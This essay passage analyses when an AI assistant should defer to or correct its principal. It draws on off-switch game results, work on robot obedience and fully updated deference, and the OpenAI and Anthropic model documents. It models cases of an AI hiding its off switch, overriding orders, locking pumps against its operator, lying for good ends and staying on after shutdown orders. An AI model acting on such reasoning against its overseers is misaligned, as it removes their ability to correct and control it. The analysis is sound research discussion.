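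Khambatta and colleagues see it as an advantage that the system follows each person's own ideal, whereas a government that nudges people has to decide what is good for them. They are probably right about choosing what to read. But they measured effects only on the reader, and an ideal can harm other people as much as an impulse can. A committed partisan may sincerely believe she should read more about how bad the other party is, and this system would help her do it.

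## Can a machine correct its principal's mistakes and still defer?

An assistant that aims at what the water manager currently wants has good reason to let her decide, but it will help her carry out her mistakes. An assistant that aims at what she would want on reflection, or at the good of everyone who uses the aquifer, can try to correct those mistakes, but it has less reason to let her decide because her decisions are no longer a reliable guide to its goal.

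The off-switch game contains a small version of this dilemma, since people can choose badly even by their own standards.

### The toddler in the car

The self-driving car has reason to keep its off switch from the toddler because her judgement is poor and because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the car is nearly certain that it should drive safely to preschool. They add that the argument rests on her limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

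They prove that a robot with no uncertainty about a plan's value should defer only to a perfectly rational human. For an uncertain robot, they assume that its belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to ask is then:

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × P(C)

S measures how quickly the human's probability of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value to her, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, S would be 0 and asking her could only do harm. The robot's incentive to ask therefore shrinks as she makes more mistakes and as the robot becomes more certain.

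A simpler kind of error shows how fast it shrinks. Suppose the pumping plan is worth either +4 or −6 to the manager, as before, and that she makes the wrong decision by her own standards with probability e. If the assistant gives the good case a probability of p, asking her is worth 4p(1 − e) − 6(1 − p)e. It stops asking once e passes a certain level:

| Probability that the plan is worth +4 | Error rate above which it stops asking | What it does instead |
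|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | Drops the plan |
| 0.6 | 50% | Either, since both are worth 0 |
| 0.9 | 14% | Carries out the plan |
| 0.99 | 1.5% | Carries out the plan |

At 99 per cent confidence, the assistant will go ahead without asking a manager who gets two decisions in a hundred wrong, even though that is a very good record for a person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* observes that a robot that thinks someone is too irrational to judge her own good has an incentive not to let her decide, even if its whole purpose is to serve her. The formula doesn't distinguish adults from children, so a machine that was good enough at judging plans would have the same reason to hide the off switch from all of us.

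### The same formula once the aquifer counts

Measured by the manager's own wishes, Δ for the pumping plan was +2.4, so the assistant had a strong incentive to ask. Now suppose the assistant's target includes the aquifer. It thinks the manager is uninformed, but it can't find a way to tell her the facts.

On the earlier figures, asking her is then worth −1.8, acting without asking −4.2 and dropping the plan 0, so:

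Δ = −1.8 − max(−4.2, 0) = −1.8

The off-switch theorem supports asking the principal only when plans are judged by her own measure. By the new measure, she approves the worst plans, so the assistant would refuse rather than ask her.

The harm depends on which mistakes she makes as well as how many. The formula in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* uses the average loss across all bad plans, regardless of which ones the human approves. In this example, it would put the value of asking at about −1.1, because it would average the plans she wrongly approves with the less harmful ones she rejects. People with a false belief or a narrow concern tend to misjudge particular kinds of plan, so a designer who knew only how often they were wrong could badly underestimate the harm.

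If the assistant can tell her the facts and she would care about them, asking is again the best option, worth +1.2 as before. So a machine with a better target than her present wishes can still defer to her if she can be brought to choose well by that target's standard.

### When a robot should ignore an order

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the same tension with orders in place of an off switch. In each round of the model, a human orders a robot to do something, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The human and the robot share a reward, a weighted sum of the features of each action. For the manager, the features might be tonnes of grain, the water level and the electricity bill. She knows the weights, but the robot has to learn them from her orders, some of which may be mistakes.

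The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows a human's order. Its *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward it expects to earn, measured by the human's weights, than it would by always obeying. The robot can gain this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

They prove that the best robot picks the action that scores highest on average across its beliefs about the weights. Following the order is always one of its options, so it can't expect to do worse than a robot that obeys blindly. It obeys every order if, and only if, the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it gradually learns the weights and eventually follows her orders only when they are the best actions available. Its long-run advantage over blind obedience is larger when she makes many mistakes, although it learns the weights more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

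This is a sound argument against blind obedience. If the manager types 900 where she meant 90, nobody should want the assistant to pump 900. But her own weights still define success, so the assistant will share any indifference she has to the villages.

The argument also assumes that the robot considers the right features. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some features from the robot's model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. When they added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it needed to but still eventually reached the greatest possible advantage.

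A version of one of their examples shows how an assistant can go wrong when its principal cares about something missing from its model. Suppose the assistant judges plans only by how much water they pump. Full pumping is then best if pumping is good, and none is best if pumping is bad. The manager orders half, because that keeps a neighbour's spring flowing. No weight on pumping makes half the single best choice, so the assistant wrongly concludes that she has made a mistake and overrides her.

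Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check for missing features. One simple method of estimating the weights makes the robot follow the human's first order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best. A robot that uses this method can obey for a trial period, ten rounds in their simulations, while it tests how often the method, given only one order, would have agreed with it. Frequent disagreement suggests that features are missing, in which case the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, the check improved the robot's results when features were missing and did not worsen its later results when they weren't.

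They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. This seems right for slips and misread orders. Because the check uses the human's orders as its standard, it can reveal something she cares about that the assistant has overlooked, but not something she has overlooked herself.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

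An assistant that defers at first may later stop. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a machine that accepts being switched off because people know something about its target that it doesn't. The machine might do better by learning what they know and then pursuing the target on its own. Once it has learned all it can, it gains nothing by deferring. If it can foresee that point, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off.

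This is harmless if the machine has learned the right target, but not if its beliefs have settled on the wrong one. Adam Gleave gives an example in the discussion below *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), a post he wrote with Rachel Freedman. An AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you beg for chocolate, it decides that you have a bias against admitting your plain tastes, and brings you vanilla.

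A machine that tries to correct its principal is especially prone to this, because people do sometimes object to things that they would accept on reflection. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that it should halve the pumping this summer, and the manager tells it to stop. How much her protest tells it depends on its target:

| | Target: what she wants now | Target: what she would want on reflection |
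|---|---|---|
| Chance that she protests if halving fits the target | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that she protests if it doesn't | 90% | 90% |
| Assistant's confidence after the protest | 51% | 91% |

Her protest almost eliminates the assistant's confidence with the first target but barely changes it with the second, because the assistant can dismiss the protest as the short-sightedness it is meant to correct. These percentages are invented, but any machine that expects its principal to protest wrongly will learn less from her protests.

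*Problem of fully updated deference* sets aside in a footnote the fact that "humans sometimes optimize bad things", but that fact is the whole difficulty when the principal is mistaken. A machine has reason to defer to people only if they are fairly good at pursuing its target. If the target is the good of the whole district, the indifferent manager is bad at pursuing it, so the machine has little reason to defer to her even before it has learned anything.

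Russell replied to the general argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Alexander illustrates the worry with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Once it has asked them what the colour is, it goes ahead. Russell objected that a machine could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero at the start. With a broad enough prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. He also argued that the machine will always announce its plans and wait, unless it is already certain what the human will decide. He added that even if its target ended up very slightly wrong, and people got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than if left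 to themselves.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He accepted that nobody would need to stop a machine that had a perfect rule for learning people's preferences. But the machine still wouldn't let people stop it, so if the rule contained even one mistake, they couldn't fix it. Alexander did not take a side. He thought the disagreement depended on whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people's wishes that nobody could correct.

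Russell's argument is the stronger one when the target is what the manager wants now, because a sensible prior will include her actual wishes and she can contradict the assistant every day. His replies are weaker when the target is what she would want on reflection, because her daily behaviour is little evidence of that and much depends on numbers the designers supplied. His point about announcing plans also assumes that the machine cares about her decision because the plan's value is its value to her. An assistant trying to correct her may have no idea what she will decide and still prefer not to ask, because it expects her to decide badly. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds two general reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

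### Warning, objecting, declining and waiting

A machine that thinks its principal is wrong has more choices than obeying her or taking over. Suppose she asks the assistant to run a plan that it believes will empty the aquifer. It could warn her and then run the plan, run it for a trial year, or decline and leave her free to find other help. It could also lock the pumps so that nobody can run the plan.

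The table shows the expected results when the aquifer is counted, based on the earlier figures. A trial year does a quarter of the damage. I assume nothing about the manager's character beyond the headings. If she doesn't care, the villages or her employer stop the plan after the trial half the time, and if the assistant declines, she finds other help half the time. In the last column, the warning is false, she rightly ignores it, and every plan she approves is sound. For simplicity, I assume delay causes no loss.

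| What the assistant does | She did not know | She does not care | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does as she asks | −1.8 | −1.8 | +2.4 |
| Warns her, then does as she asks | +1.2 | −1.8 | +2.4 |
| Warns her, then runs a trial | +1.2 | −0.7 | +2.4 |
| Warns her, then declines | +1.2 | −0.3 | +1.8 |
| Locks the pumps | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

If the manager did not know about the harm, a warning solves the whole problem and nothing more forceful is justified. If she knows and is indifferent, only locking the pumps fully protects the villages. But locking them is also the worst option if the assistant has misjudged the groundwater.

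An assistant could decide by weighing the last two columns. Compared with declining, locking the pumps gains 1.5 if the manager does not care and loses 0.6 if the warning is false, so it is the better choice if her indifference is at least 0.4 times as likely as a false warning. But the assistant has to estimate those chances itself, and if it has misread the groundwater, whatever caused that error will probably also make it too sure of its warning. The assistant also can't tell the two cases apart from the manager's behavior, because an indifferent manager and one who knows her wells better than the assistant does will both read the warning and sign the plan. This is a strong reason to prefer options that leave someone else able to put things right.

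Warnings work well in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, there is a best arrangement in which it always defers to her. But if she can tell the assistant everything she has seen, there is also a best arrangement in which it never defers. When both can share everything, the theory gives no reason to prefer her judgement to the assistant's. Giving her the last word therefore needs some further reason, such as the risk that the assistant is wrong or the value of people running their own affairs.

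Those results also assume that the two players have the same payoff. If the assistant's payoff includes the villages and the manager's does not, the assistant could turn a loss of 10 into 0 by falsely telling her that the pumps are broken. It has no need to lie to a manager who would respond to the truth, but an indifferent manager would ignore an honest warning and might act on a false one. A designer who wants a machine to correct people by informing them must therefore keep it honest in a way that does not depend on its objective.

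When the assistant objects, it warns what the plan will do and also says that it thinks the plan is wrong. This may not move an indifferent manager, but it makes it harder for the one who hasn't opened the hydrologist's report to keep avoiding the subject. If the assistant also keeps a record of its objection, her employer can read it later.

If the assistant declines to help with a plan, the manager can hire a contractor instead. This makes refusal less effective against harm, but after a mistaken refusal she loses only some help and remains in control. The off-switch game doesn't capture this advantage, because a robot that switches itself off always produces a payoff of 0, as if the plan could not go ahead without it. Refusing to start a job is usually safer than abandoning one, however. Critch and Krueger (2020) point out in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*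 that a system that stops controlling a car or an aircraft may put people in great danger, so it needs a way to hand over safely. Similarly, an assistant already running the pumps that supply a hospital can't safely refuse the manager's instructions by switching itself off.

Waiting becomes more important when the machine has many decisions ahead of it. Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds. If the human tells the robot to switch off because its first plan is bad, the robot has 99 rounds left in which a different plan might succeed. It therefore does better to disobey mildly, by staying on, doing nothing for a round and then proposing something else. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the plan but leaves the robot running. If she tells it to switch off instead, the robot can infer that she does not want its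 other plans either.

This repair relies on her not making mistakes. If she switches the robot off wrongly one time in ten and it knows this, it may again ignore her. Asking about small, simple steps would reduce her mistakes, but Freedman and Gleave compare the result to a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. One commenter doubts that people can safely judge small steps, since a person who approved a message bit by bit would have no idea what the message did. More hopefully, Freedman and Gleave find that their disobedient robots typically pause, gather information or do something cautious, and seldom go ahead with the plan the human has just rejected. The manager would worry about an assistant that sometimes stays on after she tells it to switch off, but much less than about one that drained the aquifer over her objections.

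### Paternalism and complicity

Too much correction is paternalism, in which the machine overrides a competent adult for their own good. Critch and Krueger describe a doctor who is confident that a bedridden but alert patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires his consent, and the doctor expects him to refuse. She must still ask him, and not slip the drug in with his other medicines. Critch and Krueger want AI systems to be capable of this deference, leaving a decision to a person even when they believe they know better.

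The off-switch game can't explain why the doctor should ask. She is nearly certain what would be good for the patient, and she expects him to choose badly, so in the game's terms he is in the same position as the toddler. The usual explanation is that the decision belongs to him. It remains his even if he is wrong, and even if he would later thank her for overriding him.

A machine that defers too much becomes complicit in its principal's mistakes. Critch and Krueger also imagine an AI system that manages a city's electricity grid and defers to a single person who decides to shut the grid down. Many people could suffer or die, and having respected one person's decision would be a poor excuse for the harm.

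The two cases differ mainly in who bears the consequences. The patient loses a night of his own sleep, while the person at the grid chooses for a whole city. If the manager's plan would ruin only her own orchard, the assistant should warn her, perhaps object, and then let her go ahead. If the plan would dry out the villages' wells, it seems the assistant should at least decline to help, and the case for letting others stop her is much stronger.

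An assistant that only adds up gains and losses can't distinguish a plan in which a manager loses her own water from one in which she takes somebody else's. If both plans cause a total loss of 10, both score −10. The assistant can calculate the size of the loss by counting everyone's preferences, but not whose decision it was.

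## Can standards that do not come from preferences fill the gap?

Whether the manager has a right to use the water under the villages depends on laws, professional duties and shared ideas of fairness. These apply to her even if she does not care about the villages, so a machine that followed them directly might deal with errors of ends. Researchers disagree about where such standards should come from.

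### A floor under every preference

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan propose a "non-negotiable floor" that no preference can override. The machine's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. The structure comes from constrained optimisation, which maximises an objective within fixed limits and never relaxes those limits for a better score. Refusing a request always satisfies the limits, so the machine can refuse when no other response would satisfy them, but refusal is not the default.

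Kazeev and Phan argue that developers already do something like this. Developers don't want a chatbot to share the public's misconceptions about vaccination rates, even if people would rate it more highly for agreeing with them. The same should go for values that help keep societies corrupt. In one survey, roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, and fewer than half of those in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan consider these attitudes a rational response to bad institutions. But a machine that adopted them would help people arrange bribes, which would help those institutions survive. A machine with the floor only has to refuse to help with the passport official's bribe, while Russell's machine has to find the official another way to pay the school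 fees.

The floor also removes a machine's incentive to lie to people for their own good. Patients stick to a treatment better when they are overconfident in it, so a machine scored only on results would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a limit and do not weigh it against results. The assistant may not falsely tell the manager that her pumps are broken, no matter how many wells the lie would save. It may still choose what to emphasise and when to bring it up, as an honest doctor does.

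They see the floor as partly a fragment of coherent extrapolated volition. Working out what people would want if they knew more requires accuracy and competence, and researchers can test a machine for both today. Honesty and lawfulness then apply even if idealised humanity would rather drop them.

The minimum standards work well for the manager who believes in the winter rains. They forbid the assistant from repeating her mistake to please her, and they rule out as incompetent any plan that would destroy the harvests she is trying to increase.

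It helps much less with the manager who doesn't care. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as competence, and they list "growth versus conservation" among the legitimate trade-offs that no outside benchmark can settle. On such questions they want the machine to present the range of reasonable views. The assistant would tell her about the villages, explain the case for sparing their water, and then drain the aquifer efficiently unless the law forbade it. On the earlier figures, this is better than dropping the plan only if the law would stop more than 60 per cent of the harmful plans she approves. In parts of Texas, where landowners may pump almost as much as they like, the law might not stop any of them.

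The plan does not seem to be a trade-off between growth and conservation, because her district gets the growth and the villages bear the harm. But the floor does not forbid people from shifting harm onto their neighbours by legal means. Kazeev and Phan say that a machine need not carry out every lawful request, and that separate boundaries against lawful but harmful outputs should remain. Those boundaries, which the floor does not supply, would have to protect the villages.

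Another objection is that the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment, and that its supporters present one tradition's values as neutral. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of the floor comes from within some tradition, but reply that each part of it can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself believes, and lawfulness against how predictably the authorities apply the rules. Attitudes to gender roles have no such benchmark, so one can only count how many people hold each one.

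This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that these four standards should come before others. A benchmark only measures how well a machine meets a standard, and other standards, such as tonnes of grain produced, are also easy to measure. Their better argument is that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, which they call "an objectivity of means, not of ends". This gives people with different values a good reason to accept the floor. But because the floor covers only means, it does little about the indifferent manager, whose means are already excellent.

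### Standards the villagers could accept

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even when a machine serves only one person. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and those preferences change over time and conflict across settings. Expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences consistently, but not which preferences are acceptable. The paper instead proposes aligning each system with standards that suit its social role. A narrow tool would follow standards for its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate and agree on its standards.

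Many professions already work roughly like this. An engineer serves her client, but she won't certify a dam that she expects to fail. Roles can also settle who gets to decide. A doctor, for example, must ask her patient before giving the anaesthetic. Similarly, the standards for a water manager's assistant could let the manager ruin her own orchard but require the neighbours' consent before a plan lowers the water in their wells.

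The villagers would hardly agree to a standard that lets the assistant dry out their wells for someone else's harvest, so the plan fails even though the manager is indifferent. This kind of agreement also works differently from a sum. When a machine simply added up everyone's preferences, the plan went ahead once twenty towns each gained 1 from cheaper food. If eleven villages share the loss of 14, each loses about 1.3, so every village has a stronger complaint against the plan than any town has against dropping it. (The manager's own gain of 4 is larger than either, but a bigger harvest is a poor reason to offer someone who has nothing to drink. Comparing complaints therefore takes some judgement about reasons as well as sizes.)

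A machine could learn such standards even from people who don't live by them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods don't distinguish people's judgements about a particular norm from their overall preferences. The manager will say yes if the assistant asks whether she wants the plan, but she may well say no if it asks whether a water manager may take her neighbours' supply without asking them, since she can know a rule and not care about it. The assistant can also be uncertain about the standards and ask when it isn't sure, so much of Russell's approach would still apply, with standards rather than preferences as the unknown.

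Kazeev and Phan share the doubts about preferences but disagree with the remedy. They argue that if the parties to a negotiation have bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. Suppose all the water managers in the region agree that each may pump whatever lies under their own district. The villages might have no manager to speak for them at the meeting, or they might send someone but be too poor to hold out for better terms.

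Including everyone with a stake would address the problem of people missing from the negotiation, but somebody has to decide who has a stake, and future villagers can't attend. Unequal bargaining power is harder to address. Moral philosophers known as contractualists ask what people could *reasonably* accept, regardless of what they actually sign. That test would protect the villages, but the designers would need their own view of what is reasonable, so the standard would no longer come from the negotiation.

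The objection also applies to the floor, though less strongly. Kazeev and Phan want developers to publish each version of the floor, with reasons, and let affected communities challenge it, but some of those communities will hold values that the floor excludes.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

A machine could also treat morality the way Russell's machine treats preferences, as something it does not yet know. It would give each moral theory a probability, and choose the action with the highest *expected moral value*:

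expected moral value = P(theory 1) × value by theory 1 + P(theory 2) × value by theory 2 + …

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method of this kind in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*.

Suppose the assistant considers two moral theories. Under the first, it owes nothing to people outside the district, and the plan is worth +4. Under the second, everyone counts equally, and the plan is worth −10. If it gives the first theory probability r, the plan's expected moral value is 4r − 10(1 − r), or 14r − 10. The assistant will run the pumps only if r is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The manager's indifference doesn't change this result, because it isn't evidence that strangers don't matter. Uncertainty about morality can therefore account for errors of ends, which uncertainty about her objective cannot.

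Russell raises doubts about expected moral value in *Human Compatible*. Even philosophers who defend the method accept that moral theories don't share a common scale. If the second theory treats the loss of drinking water as a violation of rights, it might score the plan at −1,000, and r would then have to be above 99.6 per cent. Neither theory determines which of the second theory's possible scores is comparable with the first theory's +4. An extreme theory can also outweigh the others. A theory with a probability of one in a thousand that scored the plan at −10,000 would subtract 10 from the total.

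It is even less clear what evidence could teach a machine which theory is true. The manager would sign the plan, and the water level would fall, whether or not draining the aquifer is wrong. The theories all fit these observations equally well, so the assistant keeps whatever probabilities its designers gave it.

People's moral judgements are the obvious evidence to try. Suppose the assistant starts at even odds on whether a plan is wrong and asks ten people, of whom eight call it wrong and two call it permissible. If people get such questions right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the odds become about 11 to 1 that the plan is wrong. If self-interest or upbringing misleads them so that they are right only 40 per cent of the time, the same answers make it about 11 to 1 that the plan is permissible. To tell which figure is correct, the assistant would need moral questions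 whose answers it already knew. Mindermann and Armstrong found much the same problem with people's wishes.

Checking for consistency helps somewhat, though a consistent theory can still be wrong. Kazeev and Phan note that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms that violated the majorities' own moral standards, and a machine could look for violations of this kind. If the manager would be furious at a district upstream for draining her wells, her anger counts against the theory she uses to defend her plan. Philosophers test theories this way, and a machine might do it well.

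Some people doubt that there is any moral truth to be uncertain about. They could take the probabilities to describe what people would accept on reflection, but this brings back idealised preferences and the question of how the reflection should go.

Moral uncertainty also gives the machine little reason to defer to the manager. She is a poor guide to what is right, so it might ask the villagers first.

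### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers don't rely on any one of these ideas alone. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but only within limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

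Much of this deals with specification error and misinterpretation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to compare job offers. The model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it shows that it is doing so and lets the user correct it.

In another example, from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user tells the model to get a 150-dollar airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. This rule corrects a specification error if she never meant "any means" to include lying, and restrains a principal error if she did. The model can follow the rule without determining which error is present,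 which is a considerable advantage of fixed limits because it is hard to infer people's wishes from their behaviour.

The Spec is more hesitant about having the model correct a principal's errors when they do not cross a limit. In the passage thezvi quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant facts or more time to think, and raise this with them, for instance before they send an angry email. It may not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make. The model can therefore use idealised preferences to choose what to bring up, but the user still decides what to do. The manager who is wrong about the winter rains needs this kind of help.

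It is less useful to the manager who sets a pumping limit every January and lifts it every July. The Spec gives the example of someone who has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and who later asks for a chocolate cake. The model checks with them and, if they confirm, places the order. Under the same rule, the manager could lift her limit in July just by confirming that she wants to. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this.

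The Spec also tells models to consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions and the people affected, which should count in favour of the villages. But the October revision moved the rule on controlling side effects from the level that only OpenAI can change to a level that users can override. Thezvi regrets the move, though it may not change much in practice. An empty aquifer is a side effect of the manager's harvest, so she could tell the assistant to disregard it. Her instruction would stand unless the plan broke the law or crossed one of OpenAI's other firm limits.

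The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 leaves more to the model's judgement. Thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's document. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains what Anthropic hopes Claude will care about and why. It also includes a version of moral uncertainty. Anthropic asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to spread its confidence over different views, while keeping a strong default towards conventional behaviour.

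| What has gone wrong | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error or misinterpretation | Read instructions in context, and check when unsure | Look for the goals and unstated standards behind a request |
| Factual error | Supply the facts, then let the user decide | Be honest, and volunteer useful information |
| Error of ends that harms only the user | Help the user reflect, then let them decide | Voice concern, but respect the user's choice |
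| Error of ends that harms others | Minimise foreseeable harm, within firm limits | Weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, and decline if necessary |

OpenAI and Anthropic also tell their models to accept human oversight, including being switched off. Russell hoped that a machine's uncertainty would make it willing to accept this without such a rule. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, even if Anthropic asks, but it may not lie to the people overseeing it or sabotage their work. A rule like this should still apply when the model has nothing left to learn about people's preferences, provided that training gets the model to follow it reliably. Training may not do this yet. According to CNA, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec.

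A model that followed either document would warn the indifferent manager and, if it judged the harm serious enough, decline to help. On the earlier figures, declining scores −0.3, compared with −1.8 for doing as she asks. The villages would depend on the model's judgement of what is serious and on documents they had no part in negotiating.

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want many centres of oversight instead of one company's view of what is good. They reject both paternalism and satisfying preferences regardless of whether those preferences are appropriate. They think users and communities should decide for themselves what a system pursues. Some people will want one that fosters their long-term development, and others will want one that follows instructions indiscriminately. The indifferent manager would presumably choose the second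 kind for her own district.
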